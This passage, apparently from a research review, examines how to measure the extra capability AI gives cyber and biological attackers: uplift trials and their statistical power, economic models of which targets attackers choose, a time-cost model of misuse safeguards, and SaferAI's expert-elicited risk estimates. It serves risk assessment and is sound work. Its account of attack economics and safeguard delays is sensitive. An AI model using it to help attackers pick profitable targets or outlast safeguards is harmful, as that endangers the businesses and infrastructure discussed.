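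On the other hand, a model has less to add for experts, who can already do much of what it offers. The trials that include more than one skill level do not settle which effect is stronger. Novices appeared to gain more in RAND's trial, and biologists appeared to gain more in OpenAI's early trial, but neither difference is well established. RAND and OpenAI also measured different outcomes. Technical participants may have been fairly likely to complete RAND's easiest chain even without AI, which would leave them less room to improve, whereas OpenAI's graders could give anyone a higher score for a better answer.

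NeuroGrid, a hacking contest described in March 2026 reports, had far more participants but no random assignment. According to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, about 73% of the 120 teams using AI completed at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the 958 teams without it, and the advantage in solve rate was largest among lower-ranked teams. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reported nearly the opposite pattern in the same contest, with large productivity gains for experienced teams and weaker results for less skilled ones. Teams chose whether to enter with AI, and a team's rank depends partly on the help it had, so neither report shows how much AI would help a given team.

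Zhang and colleagues found that novices with AI scored 28% on a virology test, while experts without it scored 22%. AI can therefore raise a novice's ceiling to a specialist's level on some written tests. The world's ceiling depends on what specialists can do with AI, which this comparison does not show. Anthropic has reported that biologists with PhDs planned significantly better with its models than with the internet alone, though even their best plans were not fully workable. The trials at Los Alamos and Active Site recruited only people with little or no laboratory experience, so they do not show what specialists with AI could do in the laboratory.

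### What a small trial can rule out

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run uplift trials and discussed 16 of their studies. The median study had 110 participants. Nine had been published, four were under review, and three were likely to stay private for security or commercial reasons. If companies are more willing to publish reassuring results, the public record will understate the uplift.

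The number of participants a trial needs depends on the effect it has to detect. If *p₁* is the success rate without AI and *p₂* the rate with it, each group needs roughly:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here *z₁* depends on how strict the significance test is, and *z₂* on how confident the researchers want to be of detecting a real effect. Taking Active Site's 6.6% as the rate without AI, and asking for a 95% chance of detection, gives these sizes:

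| True effect of AI | People per group, 5% significance | People per group, 0.5% significance |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate doubles | about 530 | about 800 |
| Success rate triples | about 160 | about 250 |
| Success rate rises fivefold | about 50 | about 80 |

Active Site's trial had about 77 people per group, enough to detect a fivefold increase in the success rate but far too few to detect a doubling reliably. Hong and colleagues had expected 19% of people to complete the core sequence without AI and 40% with it, but it turned out to be much harder. By contrast, so many people completed the Los Alamos task without AI that there was little room for improvement.

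Vaccaro and colleagues think missing a dangerous effect is worse than raising a false alarm. They recommend testing at the 5% significance level, with a sample large enough to give a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, such as a fivefold increase. They also advise against relying on strict corrections for multiple comparisons, such as the one Gupta and colleagues used, because these can hide real risks. *Principles and Guidelines*, by contrast, sets a stricter 0.5% level for new causal claims, which would make missing an effect more likely unless trials were about 50% larger.

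The stricter significance level suits a researcher who wants to establish a scientific fact, but a company deciding whether to release a model has more reason to worry about missing a real effect. The choice of the smallest effect to worry about may matter more than the choice of significance level. If everything else stays the same, a model that doubles attackers' success rate doubles expected harm, and a trial designed to detect a fivefold increase would often miss that doubling.

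When a trial finds no significant difference, Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to test whether the effect is demonstrably below a limit set in advance. Active Site's main result would pass this test if the limit were five but fail if it were two.

Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that uplift trials should not aim for statistical significance, because people and circumstances vary too much. They prefer detailed observation of where participants go wrong and how they use the model. In their pilot work, an earlier version of ChatGPT repeatedly gave people instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. Such observation can explain why a model helps or fails to help, but it cannot show whether the help is large enough to cross a company's threshold.

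### Skill with AI, and control groups without it

A trial measures how much help participants manage to get from a model. In Zhang's study, models working alone often scored higher than novices using them, so the participants were not getting the best available answers. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend adding a third condition, in which the AI works alone, to reveal this gap.

Active Site gave everyone four hours of training in using AI before the trial. Use of the models then varied widely, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. People who used AI more were not significantly more likely to succeed at the task Hong and colleagues examined. People who were struggling may have asked for more help, so this result does not show that skill is unimportant. An attacker could also practise for longer than any participant did. The public's skill with AI is changing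 too, so the same model might provide more uplift in a year.

Keeping the comparison group away from AI is also becoming difficult. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, notes that search engines now include AI and that participants may use AI at home or share what they learn with one another. Active Site blocked AI tools on its devices and network, but four people in its internet group still admitted to using them occasionally. Excluding those four people did not change the conclusions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* also notes that payment and other incentives can greatly affect performance.

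Some people no longer want to work without AI. *Cyborg evals* cites a survey by METR in which 30% to 50% of software developers said they had held back some tasks from a study because they did not want to do them without AI. The paper proposes comparing people who have the current generation of AI with people who have the next. This makes recruitment easier and measures what a new model adds, but like any comparison with existing models, it can miss a large total increase that builds up through a series of modest ones.

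### Stand-in tasks and outdated models

Researchers cannot ask participants to attack a real company or make a real weapon, so the relevance of every result depends on how well the stand-in task predicts the real one. Active Site's trial did not require people to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project. AI might be more helpful or less helpful with those parts than with the tasks in the trial.

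Vaccaro and colleagues propose checking whether performance on a stand-in task predicts performance on similar harmless tasks. They would accept, for example, a prediction that explains more than a quarter of the variation in results. That could leave up to three-quarters unexplained, and nobody can safely check whether performance on the harmless tasks predicts performance on a harmful one.

Models also change faster than researchers can run trials. Participants in Active Site's trial gained access to GPT-5 partway through, so the AI group's tools changed during the study. Keeping the same models throughout would make the comparison cleaner, but people might have stopped using those models by the time the results came out.

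RAND's trial was outdated within a month of publication, when RAND reported that Claude Code, running models from early 2026, had solved each of the same challenges in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The person in charge only had to give simple instructions and deal with stalled processes. This was not a randomised trial, but chance is unlikely to explain the difference, because almost none of the earlier participants had completed the harder challenges. The original trial studied people asking a chatbot for advice, whereas the agent in the follow-up did the work itself, so the user's skill mattered much less.

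To keep up, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past trials to estimate how uplift varies with models' scores on standard benchmarks. Researchers could then predict a new model's uplift from its scores, and run a full trial only as a spot check or when the predicted uplift was worrying. The method needs many comparable trials, and there are still few. It also assumes that benchmark scores reflect how much a model helps people in practice, which Active Site's results call into question.

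Romero-Severson and colleagues would instead run a few large trials, identify the exact points at which AI helps people, and turn them into tests that evaluators can repeat cheaply on each new model. These tests would be closer to what users need, but they would have to change when the way people use AI changes, as it did between the chatbots and the agents that RAND studied.

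## How cheaper attacks become more attacks

Cost tests and uplift trials measure how much an attack requires of the attacker, but not how many more attacks will follow when it requires less. Murray and colleagues call that increase volume uplift. They define it as a ratio: with AI, the number of attackers times the attempts each one makes, divided by the same product without AI. Estimating it requires an account of how attackers choose their targets, and security researchers were publishing such accounts long before language models could help with an attack.

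### The break-even point

For criminals who want money, Herley (2014), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, starts from a simple condition: the expected gain has to exceed the cost. The cost includes finding victims and turning access into money, and the gain is an average over all attempts, including the failures. If an attempt costs *C*, succeeds with probability *p* and brings in *G* when it succeeds, the attacker goes ahead when:

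p × G > C, or equivalently G > C ÷ p

An attack that costs $1,000 and works one time in ten is worthwhile only against targets that would yield more than $10,000. If AI halves the cost, the break-even point falls to $5,000. The number of extra attacks then depends on how many targets lie between those two figures. Two invented populations show how much this matters:

| | Population A | Population B |
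|---|---|---|
| Targets that would yield over $10,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Targets that would yield $5,000 to $10,000 | 20 | 900 |
| Targets worth attacking before the cost falls | 100 | 100 |
| Targets worth attacking afterwards | 120 | 1,000 |

The same saving produces 20% more attacks in one population and ten times as many in the other. Testing a model can't show which population is closer to the real one, because that depends on the victims.

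Wealth and many other kinds of value roughly follow a power law, in which the number of targets worth more than *v* is proportional to *v* raised to the power −α. Halving the cost of an attack then multiplies the number of worthwhile targets by 2 to the power α. If α is 1.5, there are 2.8 times as many targets, but their combined value is only 1.4 times as large, because the added targets are each worth less than the earlier ones. The number of attacks can therefore grow much faster than the money at stake.

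Some costs arise once per attack tool instead of once per victim. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, use a "toy economic model" for these:

value of an attack = profit per victim × number of victims − cost of finding the flaw and developing the exploit

An exploit that costs $100,000 to develop and earns $1 per victim needs 100,000 victims to break even. This helps explain why criminals concentrate on popular software, even though it is better protected. Attacking a program with 10,000 users is cheaper than attacking one with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper. If the development cost fell to $1,000, a program with a few thousand users could become worth attacking.

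Like Irregular, Carlini and colleagues think attackers who operate at scale can tolerate an unreliable model. If 10% of attempts fail because the model hallucinated a flaw, the attacker loses only about 10% of the value.

### Why most feasible attacks never happen

Most people neglect basic security precautions, and most of them come to no harm in a given year. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, a 2010 paper by the Microsoft researcher Herley, offers an economic explanation. It distinguishes scalable attacks, whose cost hardly depends on the number of people attacked, from targeted attacks, which take effort for each victim. Sending 10 million phishing emails costs a criminal hardly more than sending 5 million, as Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* noted when Herley presented the paper.

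A targeted attacker reaches far fewer people, so has to choose victims of above-average value to compensate. When value follows a power-law distribution, very few people are above average. Herley's example is that fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth. The targeted attacker therefore ignores nearly everyone, including people whose defences would fail at once.

A year later, Florêncio and Herley applied the argument to mass attacks in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011). Somebody who attacks a million people at once faces the sum of all their efforts to protect themselves, and the attack has to be profitable on average. Security advice often assumes instead that an attacker will find the one thing a person has neglected. Knowing the name of a customer's dog might occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but finding out the names of a million customers' dogs would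 cost far more than the information is worth.

In his later paper, Herley quantified how hard it is to find the right victims. Suppose a fraction *d* of the population is viable, meaning that the attack would succeed and repay its cost, and the attacker needs a fraction *T* of attempts to succeed. The signs the attacker uses to pick targets must then be at least *T* ÷ *d* times as common among viable targets as among the rest. If one person in 10,000 is viable and one attempt in 20 has to succeed, the ratio must be at least 500. For comparison, Herley cites a ratio of 14.5 for mammograms, after decades of research and millions of examples.

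Herley also claims that signs which are right 90% of the time when one person in 100 is viable would be right only 0.09% of the time when one in 100,000 is. His approximation breaks down at high probabilities, and the exact figure is about 0.9%. His point still holds, because an attacker who needs one success in 20 would lose money at either rate.

Cheaper attempts relax this constraint. If a success brings in $2,000 and an attempt costs $100, one attempt in 20 has to succeed. At $10 an attempt, one in 200 is enough, and the required ratio falls from 500 to 50. AI could also improve the actual ratio by researching each target. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to let criminals tailor an attack to each of thousands of victims. That would erode the distinction Herley's explanation relies on, because a person would no longer have to do the work of tailoring each attack.

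### The attacker-scarcity argument

Irregular uses the term "attacker scarcity" for the past shortage of people capable of expert intrusions. In its example, a software company with 50 employees faces little risk of such an intrusion because those few people have better targets, so the company may be poorly defended without ever finding out. As AI reduces the expertise and time that intrusions require, Irregular expects attackers to target such firms and to probe more of the exposed systems of large ones. The additional alerts would then overwhelm security teams whose procedures assume a modest number of serious attempts. CSIS's *Who Pays?* makes a similar forecast for the United States and suggests that small and medium-sized firms there may suffer most.

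Irregular and Herley agree that most potential victims escape because nobody attacks them. Herley emphasises that attacking them would be unprofitable, while Irregular emphasises that nobody has time to carry out attacks that might be quite profitable. Suppose a skilled team can attack 20 targets a year and 1,000 would be profitable. The team chooses the best 20. If AI makes it five times as productive, it attacks 100. The number of targets just beyond the break-even point doesn't affect this increase, because 900 profitable targets still remain.

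Attacks could therefore increase sharply even in a population like A, where few new targets become profitable. The increase would stop when attackers ran out of worthwhile victims, after which Herley's constraint would apply. The two constraints can also be combined by counting the expert's time as a cost, equal to what the expert could have earned from another victim.

Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that models' success rate on its hardest tier of challenges rose from near zero in mid-2025 to roughly 60% by late autumn, though the models and the supporting software changed between measurements. This is good evidence that expertise is becoming less scarce, but it doesn't show how easily attackers can find profitable victims or collect the money. Irregular also sells AI security evaluations, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion that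 old defences are inadequate.

### A model of attack and defence

Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, add the defender's decision. In the version of April 2025, their model has one object of value *V*. The attacker spends *C_A*, the defender spends *C_D*, and the attack succeeds with probability *p*(*C_A*, *C_D*), which rises with the attacker's spending and falls with the defender's. A successful attack transfers the whole value to the attacker. The expected payoffs are:

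attacker: p × V − C_A

defender: −p × V − C_D

The attacker proceeds only if the chance of success, *p*, is greater than the cost of the attack divided by the object's value (*C_A* ÷ *V*). Guo and colleagues assume that an undefended object is certain to be lost, so the defender pays for protection only if *p* < 1 − *C_D* ÷ *V*, where *C_D* is the cost of defence. For an object worth $100,000, with an attack that costs $5,000 and a defence that costs $20,000, attacking is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 5%, and defending is worthwhile if it is below 80%. If AI cuts the cost of the attack to $1,000, the attacker's minimum falls to 1%, so an attack with a 3% chance of success becomes worthwhile.

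Spending more does not guarantee the attacker a profit, since *C_A* ÷ *V* rises along with *p*. Profit depends on how much each extra dollar adds to the chance of success. Guo and colleagues believe AI will increase that amount for attackers sooner than for defenders. If they are right, *p* rises when both sides spend more, and defenders may eventually find protection too expensive to maintain.

That forecast is an assumption of the model, so the model cannot be used to confirm it. The forecast also holds only if both sides increase their spending by similar amounts. Even if an extra dollar is twice as effective for the attacker, a defender who adds three dollars for every dollar the attacker adds will still lower *p*.

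Guo and colleagues describe *p* as directly proportional to the attacker's spending. If so, each dollar would buy the same improvement, and the attacker would do best to spend either nothing or as much as possible. Their discussion makes more sense with diminishing returns. They also assume that the attacker gains as much as the victim loses, which makes attacks look more attractive than they are, since they acknowledge that victims often lose more. If the thief in the example could collect only a tenth of the object's value, a $5,000 attack would need at least a 50% chance of success to break even, instead of 5%.

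Herley's point is that most undefended people are left alone, but the model treats an undefended object as certain to be lost. Owners who know they will probably be left alone have less reason to pay for protection than the model implies. The model also includes only one object and one attack, so it can show when an attack becomes worthwhile but not how many attacks will occur. Estimating that number would require the distribution of targets and some limit on attackers' time.

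### What slows the growth

Herley considers getting money out of a bank account much harder than breaking into it. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so password thieves need money mules, people who pass the money on in a way the bank cannot reverse. Each mule is useful only once or twice, so thieves with 1,000 mules can profit from at most about 2,000 thefts, however many passwords they hold. AI that made stolen passwords free would lead to more compromised accounts but not many more losses.

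This limit has weakened for some crimes. Herley mentioned ransomware, which locks a victim's data until the victim pays, as one more possible strategy, best suited to victims without good backups. By 2025, Carlini and colleagues described it as popular, with a high expected profit per victim and readily available tools. Because victims send the money themselves, ransomware gangs do not face the mule problem in the same form.

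Labour is another limit. Advance-fee frauds begin with a cheap mass mailing, but someone then has to exchange messages with each person who replies. Herley observes that an attack isn't scalable if any of its costs grow in proportion to the number of victims. Language models can write these messages, so AI seems more likely to ease this limit than the shortage of mules.

Independent attackers also compete for the same victims, which reduces the return to each, as Herley has pointed out. If many newcomers adopt the same cheap tool, later users will earn less than early ones did, and some will give up.

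Attackers also face the risk of getting caught. *A Graph-Based Stackelberg Security Game for Trustworthy 6G Disaggregated Architecture* (2026), a model of attacks on mobile networks, subtracts both a fixed development cost and an expected cost of attribution or response from the attacker's profit. AI may do little to lower the second cost. If an attack costs $1,000 to carry out and carries an expected penalty of $4,000, making the technical work free reduces the total by only 20%. Guo and colleagues expect law enforcement to become a stronger deterrent as regulation matures, though this helps little where the police cannot reach the attacker.

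### Defenders' costs fall too

Better defence raises the break-even point by lowering *p*. If AI halves the cost of an attempt and defenders halve its chance of success, *C* ÷ *p* stays where it was and no new targets come into range. *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026) expresses the same condition as the share of attacks that defenders must block to make attacking unprofitable, which is one minus the attacker's cost divided by the reward. For a reward of $1,000:

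| Cost of an attempt | Share of attempts defenders must block |
|---|---|
| $100 | 90% |
| $10 | 99% |
| $1 | 99.9% |

Each time the attacker's cost falls tenfold, defenders have to let through only a tenth as many attacks as before, which is demanding but not hopeless.

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) works out when defence can deter an attacker altogether. In a Stackelberg model one side moves first and the other responds, so here the defender invests and the attacker then decides how hard to search for a flaw. Let *m* be the rate at which the defender finds flaws and *μ* the rate at which the defender ends a compromise. The attacker gives up if:

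m × μ > v × r ÷ c

where *v* is the value of a compromise to the attacker, *r* the productivity of the attacker's search and *c* its cost. Suppose a defender is doing just enough to meet this condition when AI halves *c*. The attacker resumes searching, and the chance of compromise jumps from zero to about 29%. To restore deterrence, the defender has to make both rates about 41% faster. Because the rates multiply, finding flaws faster can partly make up for slow repair.

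Repair may be the harder of the two to speed up. Guo and colleagues cite an average of 471 days for hospital systems to install a fix. Each fix needs testing first because a faulty update can disrupt the hospital, while an attacker whose tool fails can run it again. Guo and colleagues therefore expect attackers to benefit more in the short term, but think the advantage could later shift towards defenders as AI helps to write patches and to prove mathematically that software is free of certain flaws.

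Analysts also dispute who can afford the computing. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, warns that the best AI may become too expensive for defenders to use across everything they need to protect, while attackers can concentrate it on one part. A defender with $500,000 and 10,000 systems can spend $50 on each, and an attacker who picks 100 of them can match that with $5,000. Irregular raises the same concern about asymmetry but notes that good architecture can partly offset it, since each additional layer of defence reduces the attacker's return on further effort. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) is fairly hopeful about the longer term if investment and coordination continue.

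Defensive spending can strengthen some attackers' incentives. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models attackers who use AI to wear down AI defences. The more AI a defender deploys, the more there is to wear down, so the defender's investment raises the attacker's return on AI. In the mobile-network model, stronger defences mean that fewer attackers can profit from known routes, but they also make a new route more valuable to any highly capable attacker who remains. There could then be fewer attacks overall but a stronger incentive to raise the ceiling.

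Evaluations of attack capability leave all of this out. RAND acknowledges the omission in its work on novices, and Anterola and colleagues set defenders' gains from AI to zero in their harm model, so their figures are estimates of gross harm and may be too high. But they also calculate additional attacks as a fraction of the existing number, which they note could be too low if AI agents operate without people, because the number of attackers would no longer limit the number of attacks.

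### Attackers who do not want money

Herley's model and that of Carlini and colleagues cover only financial crime. People also break into computers out of curiosity, for a cause, to disrupt a service or to spy for a government. Many of them succeed as soon as they gain access, so they are limited by their budgets but not by the difficulty of cashing out. A group with $10,000 can afford ten attempts at $1,000 each or a hundred at $100 each, but it may stop after one success. Cheaper attempts could then raise its chance of succeeding without raising the number of attacks by nearly as much.

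Carlini and colleagues expected AI to change little for governments, partly because governments already had the resources they needed and partly because the models of early 2025 were worse than human experts. The second reason is now much weaker.

Time can replace money in models of attackers like these. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, imagine a company whose AI assistant could help novices cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. The safeguards cost a malicious user time, and the model converts that time into a change in risk. Experts estimate the number of attempts per year (*a*), the damage per success (*D*), how long people are willing to persist, and the chance of success after a given time. The risk is then:

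R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *p*(*t*) is the chance of success for someone who invests time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how many people invest that much. Uplift is the risk with the safeguarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant. (In the paper, the formula for the second of these contains the symbol for an assistant without safeguards, apparently by mistake.) If the safeguards add a delay *E* to work that would otherwise take time *t*, then:

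p(t + E) with safeguards = p(t) without safeguards

People who would have succeeded without the delay may now give up before they finish. Suppose people make ten attempts a year, each success does $10 million of damage, and half the people give up after one month and half after three. The safeguards lengthen the work from one month to three.

| | No assistant | Assistant without safeguards | Assistant with safeguards |
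|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success within one month | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Chance of success within three months | 1% | 10% | 2% |
| Expected harm per year | $0.5 million | $6 million | $1 million |

The safeguards reduce uplift from $5.5 million to $0.5 million, even though anyone who persists long enough can still succeed. The same delay would reduce uplift much less if most people were willing to spend a year trying. The estimate of how long people will persist is therefore as important as the measured delay, and it is much harder to check.

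Clymer and colleagues also simulate a sudden failure of the safeguards. With their example settings, the risk takes three months to exceed the company's limit because attempts take a long time. They call the model a toy with highly uncertain inputs and would not rely on it for harms that need only a few requests or a few days.

The model uses the same number of attempts with and without the assistant, so it can represent an assistant that makes each attempt more likely to succeed, but not one that leads more people to try. Clymer and colleagues accept that some of their assumptions are false but think all of them can be made conservative. The obvious way to do that here is to enter a higher number of attempts, but it has to be higher than the number expected with the assistant. If the safeguarded assistant doubled the attempts from ten to twenty, expected harm would be $2 million and the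 true uplift $1.5 million. Entering twenty gives an uplift of only $1 million, because the model also adds ten attempts to the world without the assistant, where nobody would have made them. The analyst would have to enter thirty to get $1.5 million.

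## Risk models that put both kinds of uplift on one scale

An AI system that makes phishing cheaper and one that helps saboteurs reach a larger power company both increase expected harm, but they change different terms of the formula. To compare them, an analyst needs a value for every term, with and without AI, and a common unit. In December 2025, Murray and colleagues, a team led by researchers at the AI risk-management organisation SaferAI, attempted this with nine risk models of cyberattacks, measuring harm in dollars per year. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues used a simpler version of the approach to produce a single figure for the harm that one advanced AI model could add.

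### Nine attack scenarios

The SaferAI team could have built hundreds of scenarios from established lists of attackers, targets and methods. To narrow these down, they favoured attacks that had been common in the past, removed duplicates and unrealistic combinations, and kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference.

The team graded attackers on RAND's five-level scale. A level 1 attacker is an amateur with several days and up to $1,000 to spend. Level 3 is comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million, and level 5 is the top cyber unit of a leading state. The last column of the table shows how expected harm changed when the team assumed attackers had the best AI of late 2025.

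| Scenario | Attacker level | Typical target | Expected harm with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and invoice fraud | 1 | Small firm or regional bank | Rises most |
| Data theft and extortion | 2 | Healthcare provider or law firm | Rises |
| Theft and sale of login details | 2 | Small or medium-sized firm | Rises |
| Denial of service | 3 | Bank, retailer or telecoms company | Rises |
| Ransomware, small firms | 3 | Firm with 75 to 250 employees | Rises |
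| Ransomware, large firms | 3 | Firm with revenue of $250 million to $1 billion | Falls |
| Sabotage, small infrastructure | 4 | Regional electricity company | Rises |
| Sabotage, large infrastructure | 4 | Electricity company serving several states | Rises |
| Espionage | 5 | Large defence contractor | Falls |

Seven of the nine scenarios therefore showed uplift. The team had selected scenarios where it expected AI to help, so this doesn't mean that AI would increase harm from seven in nine kinds of cyberattack. The team also left out some of the clearest possible cases of ceiling-raising uplift. For example, it excluded hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure because they generally can't do it, so none of the nine models would show it if AI changed that.

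Each model has the four factors of the expected-harm formula: attackers, attempts per attacker, chance of success and damage per success. To estimate the chance of success, the team divided an attack into steps using ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' tactics. They estimated the chance of success at each step given success at the previous one. Multiplying these estimates gives the chance that the whole attack succeeds.

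In the baseline, attackers have no AI, or AI too weak to help them. The team took its figures from incident reports, government agencies, police and security companies, mostly covering the previous two or three years. A specialist then reviewed each baseline. As a test, the team secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities it gave one reviewer, who objected to all three.

That is some evidence that reviewers can catch bad figures, but it can't make up for missing data. Attackers rarely publicise their failures and victims often keep quiet, so records of successful attacks are much better than records of attempts.

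### From benchmark scores to dollars

No one has measured how many more ransomware attacks follow when an AI system gets better at security puzzles, so the SaferAI team asked experts to judge the connection using tasks from two benchmarks. Cybench contains capture-the-flag exercises, and BountyBench uses real software flaws from programmes that pay people for reporting them.

The experts considered several tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, they imagined an AI system that could reliably solve it and all easier ones, but would usually fail at anything harder. They then estimated a factor in the risk model, such as the number of groups that would attack small firms if they had this system. Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range.

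The team used the answers to estimate risk at two levels of AI capability. The first matched the best published scores of late 2025, 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. The second was a hypothetical system that could solve all the tasks. The first level is now out of date. By July 2026, leading models scored about 93% on Cybench, and Anterola and colleagues rejected the benchmark as an indicator because it was saturated.

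The benchmarks also fit some scenarios better than others. Phishing has the largest estimated uplift, but neither benchmark tests social engineering, the manipulation of people. Experts therefore had to infer how persuasive an AI system would be from its performance on technical tasks.

The team combined the estimates using Monte Carlo simulation. Each run picks one expert at random, draws a plausible value for each factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values to get a figure for annual harm. Many runs produce a distribution, from which the team can calculate average harm or the chance that harm exceeds a given amount. Each run uses only one expert's values so that an optimist's view of one factor isn't mixed with a pessimist's view of another.

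### Human and simulated experts

The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They covered only one scenario, ransomware against small firms, which alone required 50 estimates from each expert. The experts made their estimates separately, discussed them in an online workshop, and then revised them.

For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 descriptions of five cybersecurity specialists and had it answer as each one. A human expert checked the results for implausible values.

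The simulated experts also estimated the small-firm scenario, so the team could compare them with people. The two groups' estimates of the chance of completing a step differed by 6% on average and by at most 15%. The simulated experts' estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were up to 70% lower. Because these differences multiply, the two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten.

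If the same gap exists in the other eight scenarios, the published estimates of uplift may be much too low. But the human answers are not a reliable standard either. One expert, who apparently overlooked the baseline, estimated that a factor's value with AI would be a third of its baseline value, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI.

The number of attackers is hard to estimate because the experts disagreed about how newcomers would operate and what would hold them back, and a benchmark score can't settle that disagreement. Some argued that technical skill is not the main obstacle to joining an established ransomware group, since one group had demanded a deposit of one bitcoin from new partners. Others expected newcomers to work alone, although victims may not take a threat from an unknown group seriously.

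Using simulated experts could also be circular, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) warns, because the systems producing the estimates resemble the systems under assessment. The paper, which Murray co-authored, draws on a workshop with 22 specialists. The participants still wanted the method tested, because people who understand both AI and a particular kind of attack are scarce and expensive.

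### Efficacy, volume and target uplift

Murray and colleagues measure efficacy uplift, like volume uplift, as a ratio:

efficacy uplift = chance of success with AI ÷ chance of success without AI

For volume uplift, attackers × attempts per attacker takes the place of the chance of success.

If AI raises the number of attackers from 100 to 150 and the attempts each makes from 10 to 12, volume uplift is 1.8. If it also raises the chance of success from 10% to 15%, efficacy uplift is 1.5. Multiplying the two gives 2.7 times as many successful attacks.

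AI from late 2025 improved the chance of success in every scenario except data theft and espionage. Volume uplift was largest for phishing and data theft, so harm rose in the data-theft model even though the average attempt was no more likely to succeed.

The team also calculated how much each of the four factors contributed to the change in harm. They used logarithms so that the contributions add up even though the factors multiply. If AI doubled the number of attackers and quadrupled the damage per success, total harm would rise eightfold, and the method would attribute one-third of the increase to the number of attackers and two-thirds to the damage per success.

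No factor dominated across the nine scenarios, and AI did not consistently help weaker attackers more than stronger ones, or the reverse. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest driver. The simulated experts' explanations included the greater risk of attracting the police and a lack of infrastructure for more attacks. This suggests that AI does not mainly let the same criminals attack faster. But the estimates came mostly from one AI model and were least reliable for quantities such as the number of attempts.

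The two scenarios in which harm fell also need careful interpretation. The simulated experts argued that the AI tools of the time could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, which is plausible. However, part of the fall came from the way they expressed uncertainty. For quantities such as damage, the team calculated the average from the lower limit, the most likely value and the upper limit:

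average = (lower limit + 4 × most likely value + upper limit) ÷ 6

Suppose the baseline for damage has a lower limit of $1 million, a most likely value of $2 million and an upper limit of $15 million, which gives an average of $4 million. If a simulated expert keeps the first two values but gives an upper limit of only $3 million with AI, the average falls to $2 million. This halves expected harm, although the expert may have had no reason to think that AI makes very costly attacks less likely. The simulated experts often gave narrower ranges like this.

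Target uplift is an attacker's ability to move on to larger, more valuable and possibly better-defended victims. It has no formula, so the researchers compared paired scenarios in which attackers of the same level choose either small or large targets. If AI mainly helped attackers reach larger victims, activity against the large targets should grow more.

The ransomware pair showed no clear sign of this. AI increased the number of groups attacking small firms and the number of successful attacks on them, while the number of groups attacking large firms hardly changed and successful attacks on those firms rose only modestly. The infrastructure pair gave a mixed result. More attackers targeted large electricity companies, especially at the hypothetical higher level of AI, but successful attacks grew less against large companies than against small ones.

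Even a clear increase against large targets would have been weak evidence of a new ability, because the baseline for each pair already includes attacks on both. The increase might only mean that groups were more often choosing an option that some of them already had.

The higher level of AI did suggest one way a ceiling could rise abruptly. For attacks on large infrastructure, the simulated experts consistently wrote that late-2025 AI could not meaningfully help with sophisticated exploits. They expected that a system that solved every benchmark task could, which would remove a bottleneck and make the whole attack more likely to succeed.

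### Attacks with no baseline

A ratio cannot measure uplift for an attack that does not yet occur. If AI led to five attempts a year where there had been none, volume uplift would be five divided by zero, which is undefined. It would also be undefined for 500 attempts, though the danger would be far greater.

Murray and colleagues acknowledge this limit and give the example of unskilled hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium processing plant. They assume nobody currently does this, so the baseline numbers of attackers and attempts are both zero. An analyst could still estimate annual harm in dollars by choosing absolute numbers for a world with AI, but justifying those numbers is a different task from judging whether an existing type of attack will become twice as common.

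A completely novel attack is harder still, because the analyst may not know what to model. The team considers such an attack an "unknown unknown" that needs a different approach, so the team's method is better suited to attacks that become cheaper or more effective than to attacks that become possible for the first time.

Very large attacks are also hard to model. The researchers asked experts for ranges around an average, but people are poor at judging intuitively how much rare disasters should add to that average. The researchers recommend modelling the extremes separately, particularly for damage per attack. Their current estimates could also be too high because they leave out improvements in defence.

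Jackson and colleagues identify other reasons for caution. A set of scenarios covers only part of the possible harm, so its total may be a lower bound. A lower bound can still help a defender decide which weakness to fix first, but it is less suitable for showing that an AI system is safe enough. Most risk models also treat their factors as independent, although an AI system good at one step of an attack will often be good at others. Estimating all the relationships between factors quickly becomes impractical, because 5 factors form 10 pairs and 10 factors form 45.

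Researchers also can't check predictions of catastrophic attacks against a record of such attacks. Common attacks leave records, but as criminals make AI part of their ordinary work, it is becoming harder to observe what they achieve without it. In a few years, there may be little recent data on this baseline.

The SaferAI team advises against using its exact figures for decisions at this stage. It considers them more useful for comparing risks, setting priorities, and showing experts exactly where they disagree.

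### An estimate of $67.9 billion a year

Anterola and colleagues wanted a figure that they could relate to companies' thresholds. They divided cyberattacks into ten categories across five tiers of attacker, and for each category calculated:

added harm = existing attempts × proportional increase in attempts × chance of success × damage per success

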